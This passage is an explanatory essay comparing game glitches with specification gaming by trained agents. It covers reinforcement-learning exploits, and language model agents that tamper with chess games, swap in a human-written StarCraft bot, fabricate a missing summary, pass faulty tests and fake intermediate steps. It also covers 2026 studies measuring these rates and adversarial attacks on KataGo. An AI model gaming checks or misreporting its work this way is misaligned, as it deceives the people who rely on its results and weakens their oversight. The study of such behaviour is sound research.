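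The teams then developed the kinds of strategies the researchers wanted. After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. At around 100 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy.

After 380 million games, the seekers learned to "surf". A seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could hold on to it and push itself forward, and the box moved too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because pushing forward off the crate pushes the crate backward.

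Mario's wall jump also involves ground contact, but that game does check for ground and wrongly detects it. The simulator didn't check for ground contact before letting agents move. A reviewer could have noticed the missing check in the code, as with the unchecked world numbers in *Super Mario Bros.* There was little warning in the training record. Someone who stopped after 300 million games would have seen about 190 million in a row without a major new strategy.

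Baker and colleagues left surfing in the simulator, and the hiders learned to defend against it by locking all the boxes before building their shelter. This defense worked only partly, and the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often did not have time to lock everything.

OpenAI says that agents exploited the environment or the physics engine "quite often". Hiders also dealt with ramps by pushing one into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

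OpenAI attributes the vanishing ramps to the way the simulator handles contact between objects. Many simulators let objects overlap slightly and then push them apart, so a push in the wrong direction could send a ramp out the far side of a wall. If that is what happened, the cause is close to that of the wall moonwalk in *Super Mario Bros.*

### A penalty that only slowed the agents down

In another version of the game, the seekers scored by collecting food, and the hiders lost points whenever they did. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The seekers could not move on their own during that phase, but the rules allowed the hiders to push them.

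The researchers also deducted points from hiders that went too close to the walls, to keep them near the food. They tried several versions of this penalty.

| When the penalty applied | Samples of play before the hiders learned to trap the seekers |
|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion |

Each extension of the penalty doubled the training required, but the hiders learned the strategy every time. When the penalty applied throughout, they stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers toward the corner. The penalty made the strategy harder but did not correct the false assumption that a player who can't move will stay put. Someone who tested the strictest version for only 100 billion samples could have thought the penalty worked.

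### Leaving the battle

The StarCraft challenge also had a flaw in its environment. Jakob Foerster, another researcher on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their soldiers. *StarCraft II*'s own computer player then took over, and it was fairly good at winning.

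The designers had assumed that the agents would control the soldiers for the whole battle and had not checked who was in control when a battle was won. The closest glitch found by humans may be the one in *Pokémon Platinum*, where the run depends on the game's protection against interrupted saves. Both exploits use software that takes over when something goes wrong.

The team fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer intervene. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the case as a reward flaw if the team had instead penalized the agents for leaving. The category therefore depends partly on which fix the team chose, which makes it a poor guide to the original mistake.

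The order of events is uncertain too. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the designers had fixed the shield exploit. But Foerster writes that this happened in "the first experiments", which used no shaping rewards, and the shield exploit depended on rewards for damage. The two exploits may come from separate experiments, so they are weak evidence that fixing one flaw leads agents to exploit another.

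### A learned copy of Doom

Sometimes the environment is itself a neural network. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a model to imitate part of the shooting game *Doom*. One network compressed each screen into a short list of numbers, and another used those numbers to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small agent inside this imitation, which can take much less computation than running the original environment.

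In some games during the initial experiments, the agent found ways to move that kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither works in the real *Doom*. The model had learned only from the situations in its training data, and the agent reached others where the model's predictions were wrong. The agent could also see the model's internal numbers, which the researchers compared to a player having access to the game engine's memory.

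The mistake was to assume that a model that predicts ordinary play well would stay accurate when an agent was trained to maximize its score in it. Tool-assisted speedrunners have a similar problem when a run works only because of an emulator error. An emulator's programmers can compare it with the console and correct the specific instruction, but a learned model has no line of code for fireballs that someone could fix.

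Testing the agent in the original game shows whether its strategy works outside the simulator. This requires access to that game, which is easy to obtain for *Doom*.

### A million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a game bug using an evolution strategy, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. They started with a neural network containing about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, made 798 copies with small random changes, and had each copy play a game. They combined the changes in the 50 best copies, giving the highest scorers more weight, and repeated the process. The method uses only the final scores, without any information about which actions earned the points.

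One network completed the first level of the Atari game *Q\*bert* and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game evidently should have moved on to the next level, but instead the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why, and the underlying bug is unknown.

The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. The games differed only in how long the network waited at the start, up to 30 moves. Its average score was 263,242, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. The bug therefore seems to depend on timing, like many speedrunning tricks. Researchers with a saved network can rerun it from the same starting position, so they have a much better chance of finding the cause than the *Wind Waker* players who first got past the barrier.

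Another solution for the same game exploited a flaw in the reward. The agent jumped off a platform when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could repeat the trick. This resembles the extra-life trick that Nintendo built into *Super Mario Bros.* The false assumption was that losing a life always leaves a player worse off.

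### Why these stories give no rate

These examples don't show how often trained agents exploit their games. Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for stories of AI surprising its creators, especially with behavior that could seem unsafe. They posted the request on social media and approached people they thought might have a good story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. They selected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and the rest from published accounts and interviews.

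The list of cases kept by Krakovna and colleagues has a similar origin. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced it, merged several earlier lists and invited readers to submit more cases. The list includes only behaviors that are "clearly hacks", not solutions that are merely poor. Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, and some cases appear in both collections, so the two are not independent evidence of how common such behavior is.

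The rate of exploits can't be calculated because nobody counted all the training runs in which one could have appeared. The 26 stories would amount to a rate of 2.6 percent if they came from 1,000 experiments, or 0.0026 percent if they came from a million. The true rate could also be much higher than an estimate based on these stories, because researchers can't report exploits they never notice. The StarCraft team might have missed one if it had looked only at the rising rewards. Researchers are also less likely to send in the tenth example of something familiar than the first.

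The *Q\*bert* study comes closer to giving a rate of exploits because it reports ordinary runs along with the surprising one. Its main results cover three training runs of the evolution strategy on each of eight Atari games. Only one of those 24 runs has an average score high enough to suggest the million-point bug. But an exploit that added just a few hundred points would not stand out in a table of scores, so the rate of one in 24 covers only exploits large enough to notice.

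## Language model agents that game their tasks

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, told several language models to win at chess against a strong chess program. Some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) names OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 among them. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Palisade had not trained its models on the chess task, whereas the agents that surfed on boxes in hide-and-seek needed hundreds of millions of games to find their exploit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points out that the chess task was a single toy setting, so it provides little evidence of how common such behavior is elsewhere.

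A more public case came in October 2026 at StarSkirmish, an online arena where language models write bots, programs that play *StarCraft: Brood War*. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept losing to human-made bots while spectators watched, then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest human-made bots, and used it instead. Kai McPheeters, who runs the arena, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Kotzer's headline describes the model as "frustrated", but the word comes from a spectator's post, and Kotzer quotes none of the model's own reasoning.

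Astra had a lot to gain. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) later had nine models write five bots each, with an hour per bot and no internet access. Astra's bots were the best of the nine models', yet they won only 7 percent of their games against Stardust and two other top human-written bots. Under these rules, a model's entry is whatever is in its folder when the hour ends. The models also start with the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard libraries, so they are allowed to use some of other people's work. McPheeters wanted to know how good a bot a model can write, but the score measures only how good the bot in the folder is.

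### What a language model changes

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model writes a command, and a program runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or time runs out.

A language model agent gets its task in words. The agent that steered the boat in *CoastRunners* received only a score, so it had no information that its designers wanted it to finish the race. A language model can read an instruction to finish, and it has learned enough about races from text to infer much of what the instruction leaves out, which is a reason to expect less gaming. But instructions can be vague or conflict, and then it is hard to tell whether a model broke a rule or followed one reasonable interpretation of it.

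A language model agent's environment is usually a working computer. An Atari agent can only move a joystick and press a button, while an agent with a command line can write and run its own programs. The files around its task may include the tests that will grade it, as Thaman notes of SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming. Designers therefore have many more possible exploits to prevent than they do in a game.

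The model has probably also read about exploits, including published lists of specification gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) took the tasks in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* from a set published in 2017. They worried that models might recognize the tasks and imitate safe behavior, so they did not explain the tasks in their prompts.

A language model's knowledge can lead to an exploit even when another program is playing. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with *NetHack*. Researchers used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to build a reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent was supposed to descend several levels into the dungeon and find a character called the Oracle. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than any earlier method.

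The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate. During a hallucination, the game keeps changing how every monster looks, and eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success identified monsters by their appearance, so it counted this as meeting the Oracle. Hallucination works as *NetHack*'s designers intended, so the flaw was in the reward, much like the one that kept an agent watching flowers in *Pokémon Red*. Earlier agents had not found this exploit. The researchers suspected that the better reward had made their agent explore more widely and reach rarer parts of the game.

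What an agent has already learned can also keep it from using an exploit. OpenAI trained an agent to play *Minecraft* by having it imitate online videos of people playing, then rewarded it for making useful items. The agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward even though the agent couldn't use the item. A version that had learned from only the opening minutes of human games did not use this exploit. The researchers thought it had learned to craft properly well enough to reach later rewards, which the fake items could not unlock.

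Sometimes the judge is also a language model. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, one model wrote programming puzzles and a second labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described simple code as requiring impressive skills, and the second repeated those descriptions in its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model the code without the comments.

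### Counting on a fixed set of tasks

These stories, like the anecdotes about game-playing agents, don't show how often the behavior occurs. Three studies from 2026 gave several models the same tasks and counted how often the models gamed them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings and chose the exploit in each one beforehand. Only the data entry setting and the two programming settings involve coding.

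| Setting | The task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the conversation | Leaving out the link more often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarize a set of articles, one of which is missing | Making up a summary without mentioning the problem |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should see | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant more often than a similar email about other software |
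| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales while short of a quota | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Programming, easy and hard (two settings) | Write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong | Passing all the tests, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score highest | Choosing that answer |
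| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more | Choosing the bad action |

In the customer service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference between two rates. A model that left out the link with 30 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, for example, would have a gaming rate of 20 percent. The subtraction keeps ordinary forgetfulness out of the count. Negative differences count as zero, so chance alone can give a harmless model a small positive rate.

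Thaman tested agents on longer computer tasks: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Every task could be solved honestly. A program applied fixed rules to a log of everything the agent did and sorted exploits into six categories.

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes answers from material near the task that it was not supposed to use |
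| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that measure its work |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and fakes their results |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow check or a stand-in measure without doing what it stands for |
| Special-casing | Fits its answer to the checks it can see, so that it fails on others |
| Denial of evaluation | Disrupts the scoring to avoid a bad result |

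Thaman describes these categories as "identified", which suggests that observed runs helped shape them. But the rules for applying them were fixed, and Thaman warns that these rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

Çağatan and Zhao adapted nine small grid worlds from 2017 and kept their categories. In each world, an agent reads a map made of text characters and chooses a direction to move. Five worlds have two scores, an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. A high reward with a low hidden score is a sign of gaming. In one of these worlds, the agent should water tomatoes but can instead make them all look watered. The other four worlds have a single score and test whether an agent copes with hazards or changed conditions.

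### What the counts show

Every model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Thaman found lower rates, and found no gaming by two newer Claude models on the standard tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
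|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
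| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one had no recorded exploits and the other had them in nearly an eighth of its runs, so ability alone does not explain gaming. Exploit rates also depend on how much the tasks encourage gaming, which is probably a large part of why the rates in this study are lower. In three of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, by contrast, a model cannot get full marks honestly.

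Small differences in the table mean little, because a rate of zero in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent. Thaman also reports rates as low as 0.3 percent for a single type of work. But each model seems to have done only about 60 steps of each type plus some longer chains, so one exploit would already put the rate above 1 percent.

The rules could also have missed exploits. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs and no missed exploits among 50 unflagged ones. But finding none in 50 is compatible with misses in nearly 6 percent of unflagged runs, which is higher than most of these models' recorded exploit rates. The large gaps between models at the top and bottom of the table are much more reliable.

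The most common exploits were sequence manipulation, at 31 percent, and leakage, at 24 percent. One caption lists tampering second, at 19 percent, and gives the combined share of the top two as over half, which is correct only if leakage is second.

Whether the untrained models were gaming anything is less clear in the grid worlds. One world has a shortcut that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A player exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the shortcut only then, but all four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there. They seem to have ignored the supervisor altogether, even though GPT-5-mini's average observed reward of 28.1 and hidden score of 13.4 look like the result of gaming.

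In the boat race world, an agent can step back and forth over one rewarding square instead of completing laps, much like the boat in *CoastRunners*. GPT-5-mini did this, but its observed reward was only 9.4 out of about 50, lower than its hidden score of 12.7. With a reward this low, the exploit is hard to distinguish from bad play.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the three studies gives a rate for models like Astra.

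### Training that rewards results

Most reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after such training. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent. A 170 percent increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent.

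The average increase was 43 percent in settings without coding and 301 percent in coding settings, which brought the rate in coding settings to about four times its original level. One possible reason is that much of the training used programming tasks. Another is that some untrained models could not get far enough to reach the exploit in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

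Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, two models with the same design and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, with a similar gap in all four types of work. Because the models' later training differed in more than one way, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

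Thaman found a difference in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Anthropic comparison is weak evidence, because the model with the higher rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also the older one, and its successors may have had better training.

Çağatan and Zhao had more control because they did the training themselves. They started with small Qwen models that scored badly on four of the grid worlds and showed no such gap between observed and hidden scores. After reinforcement learning on the observed reward, the two largest models stepped back and forth over the same square in the boat race, earning about 22 points while their hidden score stayed near zero.

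The models read the map well enough to find the nearest reward almost at once, and training strengthened that habit before they had completed a lap. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, and rewarding more varied output. None of these fixed the problem in the worlds where they tried them.

### Harder work and longer thought

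Thaman made the tasks harder by adding data, tightening limits and including misleading material, but left the exploits unchanged. A typical honest solution then took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero had the largest absolute increase, from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, but V3's rate rose more than sixfold, from 0.6 to 3.9 percent. A model's low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor predictor of what it will do when the honest solution is harder.

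Longer chains of tasks also led to more exploits, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. Agents can check their own work until then, but the fifth step is the first one graded with data they cannot see. Thaman thinks shortcuts become more attractive when an agent cannot tell whether its honest answer is right.

With more time to reason, a model might reconsider a careless shortcut or work out a clever one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models whose reasoning effort they could adjust gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models had their highest rates of gaming, or tied for them, with no reasoning.

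### Forbidding the exploit or removing it

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. The first offered the model a way out in the three settings where the task was impossible, such as skipping the missing article. This sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models' average rate across the settings stayed the same or rose slightly. In the data entry setting, the rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent.

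The researchers also told models directly not to use the exploit. Exploit use fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in sales but much less in programming. The test was generous because the instruction named the exact exploit the researchers were measuring, which a developer can do only for exploits they have already thought of.

Thaman instead changed the environment by removing unnecessary files, protecting the grading program, checking intermediate steps and varying details from run to run. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The starting exploit rate is higher than the 13 models' average of about 4.6 percent on standard tasks, so this experiment probably also included harder or longer tasks.

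| Change | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Varied details | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protected grading | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

If each change had removed its usual share of the gaming that the others left, the combined rate would have been about 1.3 percent. The actual rate was slightly lower, perhaps because agents blocked from one route could often use another until all four changes were in place. The changes remove opportunities for gaming, but the models may be just as inclined to use any that remain.

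### Flawed training, misunderstanding or a knowing shortcut

Training on flawed rewards can lead language models to game their tasks. Dharna and colleagues recount how a team at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a language model to write text that another program would rate as positive. The model learned to steer every story, however it began, toward a wedding party. In a more recent case, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code to fit particular tests at least partly to training that rewarded the habit.

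Outsiders cannot see how most commercial models were trained, so they cannot connect a model's gaming to its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they do not know how much of the gaming carries over from exploits that earned rewards in training, and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that such training teaches. Repairing the flawed rewards would deal with exploits that carry over, but might do little about a general habit of looking for whatever scores well.

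Misunderstanding explains some of the grid world results. In one world, which tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score, but it behaved safely by accident. Its written reasoning showed that it walked to the square that switches it off because it mistook the square for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested this explanation in the boat race by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, while the Thinking model had scored 48 without that instruction. The instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so misunderstanding seems to have mattered a great deal in this case, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem.

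The sales setting is also ambiguous. The instructions make the quota the model's "top priority" and tell it only to "avoid" large discounts and selling a product that is about to disappear. The one valid sale is worth about $30,000, but the model needs $45,000. A human employee might reasonably think that a slightly larger discount was acceptable. The version that almost eliminated gaming strictly prohibited both practices and added rules against recording unconfirmed sales and claiming a colleague's sales. It may have worked largely because it made the task clear.

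Other cases look more like shortcuts taken knowingly. In one data entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article was missing, read the program that would check its work, and made up a summary in the required format. It understood the facts, but it may have thought that the user wanted every entry filled. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72 percent of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. The models usually presented the exploit as ordinary efficiency. One that was supposed to search a large log found a ready-made index nearby and reasoned that checking it would be "much more efficient".

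Such passages are evidence of what a model had noticed, but weaker evidence of why it acted, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. The Claude models also gamed tasks at high rates with no reasoning, which suggests that some gaming needs no deliberate plan.

These explanations can be true together. In another grid world, small models misidentified water as the goal and walked into it, which ended the game. Because each step subtracted a point, walking into the water early scored better than wandering for a long time, so training reinforced the mistake.

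If a model games a task only because the instructions are unclear, a clear prohibition should stop it. That is roughly what happened in the sales tasks. In the programming tasks, models often kept satisfying the faulty test even after they were told not to write code for particular tests and to report any that were wrong, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their behavior there.

McPheeters could try the same comparison with Astra by restoring its access to Stardust and telling it, in half of the runs, that it must write the whole bot itself. If Astra used Stardust only in the runs without that instruction, the original task was probably unclear. If it used Stardust in both sets of runs, unclear wording would be a much less plausible explanation.

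## Which lessons carry over to learned systems

Two lessons from the history of game exploits carry over fairly well to learned systems. People can know every rule of a system without knowing how it will behave, and a catalog of past exploits shows where to look but not what comes next. However, we can't infer that a learned system has few exploits left once discoveries slow down, or that patching each exploit as it appears will eventually make the system sound.

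### Knowing the rules but not the behavior

The best support for this inference comes from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property that depends only on a program's behavior and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

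To illustrate the proof with a game, suppose a tool could determine whether any given game ever shows its credits. For any program, we could build a game that first runs the program with the screen off and then shows the credits. The credits appear only if the program stops, so the tool would show whether it stops, and Turing proved that no tool can do this for every program. The same argument works if the game ends by letting a character through a locked gate.

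*You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proves that the *New Super Mario Bros.* series and both *Super Mario Maker* games can pose the same problem. The proof uses levels that work as counter machines, which are simple computers that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or check whether a counter is zero. Two counters are enough for any computation.

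In these levels, a counter is the number of Goombas, a common enemy, standing in one place. Mario adds a Goomba by taking one path, removes one by taking another, and can take a third only if no Goombas are there. His route carries out the program, and he can reach the goal only if the program stops. Therefore, no method can tell, for every such level, whether Mario can finish it.

Demaine and colleagues proved that a general-purpose computer can fit on a single screen of *New Super Mario Bros. Wii*, but only if the game has no timer and its pipes never stop releasing Goombas. The real game has a timer, and its pipes stop when eight Goombas are on the screen. *Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (2012) proves a weaker result about the original *Super Mario Bros.*, that deciding whether Mario can reach the goal of an enlarged level is NP-hard. This means the problem is at least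 as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the puzzles grow.

A real console has a fixed amount of memory, so these impossibility results don't apply to it. In principle, someone could start from the first state, try every combination of buttons, and repeat this from each new state until no more appeared. But an NES has 2^16,384 possible states, or about 10^4,932. If there were a computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had checked a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^116. Many of the possible states may never occur in play, but finding out which ones would require much of the same search.

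One objection is that designers rarely need to know everything a program can do. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can prove a particular fact about a particular program, as Dullien did for the table of passwords. Programmers can also use restricted languages whose automatic checkers rule out whole classes of mistakes.

Even so, the inference carries over to learned systems and is probably stronger there. A language model agent with a command line can write and run new programs, so predicting everything it might do includes predicting what those programs do. Its designers also lack the game programmers' advantage of having written the rules by which the system chooses its actions.

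### What a catalog can predict

Old exploits can reappear in learned systems. Dharna and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly, scoring them by the horizontal speed of their centers of mass. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of learning to walk, because falling moved their centers of mass quickly. In 2019 David Ha found closely related exploits with reinforcement learning in a different simulator. Someone who knew about Sims's creatures could have checked for falling before training began.

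Predictions get worse as the tasks become less alike. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports tests of detectors trained on one kind of gaming and used on another. The kinds were telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), making answers longer because length scores well, and gaming programming tasks. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a gamed answer above an honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. Detectors had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77 when they moved between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when they moved to or from programming.

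The Mario catalog has a similar limit, since up to 37 percent of the glitches in *Super Mario 64* belong to categories with no earlier example. The inference that known exploits don't reliably predict new ones therefore carries over to learned systems, although a catalog can sometimes predict the next exploit if the new task is very similar to an old one.

### When discoveries slow down

A falling discovery rate is good evidence about what the same search will find next, which the Good–Turing estimate measures, but it is much weaker evidence about what a different search will find. Researchers can test this directly with programs that play the board game Go, because they can train a new opponent whenever they want.

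KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, called an adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. Amateurs can defeat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

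In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. Judged by those results alone, it would have seemed to have few weaknesses left.

The researchers then trained a new adversary separately. It won 81 percent of its games, although its training took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defended program. The defense had some effect, because the new adversary won only 4 percent of its games when the defended program searched eight times as many positions before each move. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42 percent of its games against a much longer search. A slowdown in discoveries shows only that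 one way of searching is running out of exploits to find, so it can't be used to infer how many remain.

### Patching one exploit at a time

Patching ordinary software makes sense because a repaired check usually stays repaired, and one change can remove several exploits, as it did in the *Ocarina of Time* remake. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list repeatedly patching the environment and the reward among the methods developers use when training reasoning models.

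The Go experiments also offer some support. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenses. The researchers suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

So far, new attacks have kept appearing. KataGo's developer began adding positions based on the ring attack to its training in December 2022, and a year later the program no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that adversary with 8 percent of the computing power used for the defense. A slight variation on its old strategy raised its win rate from 0 to as high as 92 percent. A different attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples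 of both attacks to the training, but another version of the ring attack still worked.

| Defense | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Another ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further training, including on both attacks above (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
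| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring attack by a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The last row is for a new program the researchers trained, so the weakness does not come from KataGo's type of network. They suspect it comes from how these programs learn, by playing against themselves. People can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring attack, but KataGo learned to handle the examples it saw without learning what they had in common.

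A patch can itself be exploited. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 experiment in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining a model on each discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent unforeseen ones. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, but results from Go support the conclusion, though Go is only one game. Patching can make exploits rarer and harder to find, but it produces a sound system only if the repairs fix the underlying cause or the possible exploits are few enough to remove entirely.

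### Where the comparison weakens

Glitch hunters want to break a game, and many will study a useless glitch. Training selects only for score, so it doesn't reinforce glitches that don't raise the score. It also tends to find exploits that an agent can reach through a series of small improvements, while a person may spend years on a trick that gives no reward until it works.

A language model agent can search in either way. In an experiment reported in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 computer tasks without solving them as intended, and confirmed that 331 of the tasks, about 18 percent, were exploitable. This figure counts tasks in which a deliberate search succeeded, and agents may use such exploits much less often when nobody has asked them to.

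The flaws can also be in different places. A game glitch comes from code that people wrote and can repair, but a trained agent's flaw can be in the network that chooses its actions, which nobody wrote. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, the error is in its network and not in the rules of Go. Its developer had no faulty line of code to correct, so he could only change the training and test the result.

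A model trained in one bad habit can develop others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of programming exploits from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Glitches in programmed games don't spread this way, so passing through a wall in Mario doesn't change how the game handles lives or scores.

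Another difference is that instructions in words leave open questions that code has to settle. People who disagree about the Minus World can at least look up what the code does. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give people better directions or nudge them toward destinations that are easier to reach. Both would satisfy users, and you can't tell from the instruction alone whether the second is cheating.

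The evidence on both sides is also selective. Fans have spent decades studying Mario and *Tetris*, and AI researchers are more likely to retell a failure if it is funny. Two collections of entertaining surprises will probably resemble each other more than ordinary games resemble ordinary AI systems. Measured rates of gaming help somewhat, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling them because each rate depends on the study's tasks and setup. It recommends that such studies also report whether the behavior continues once the loophole is closed.

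### A failure of abstraction

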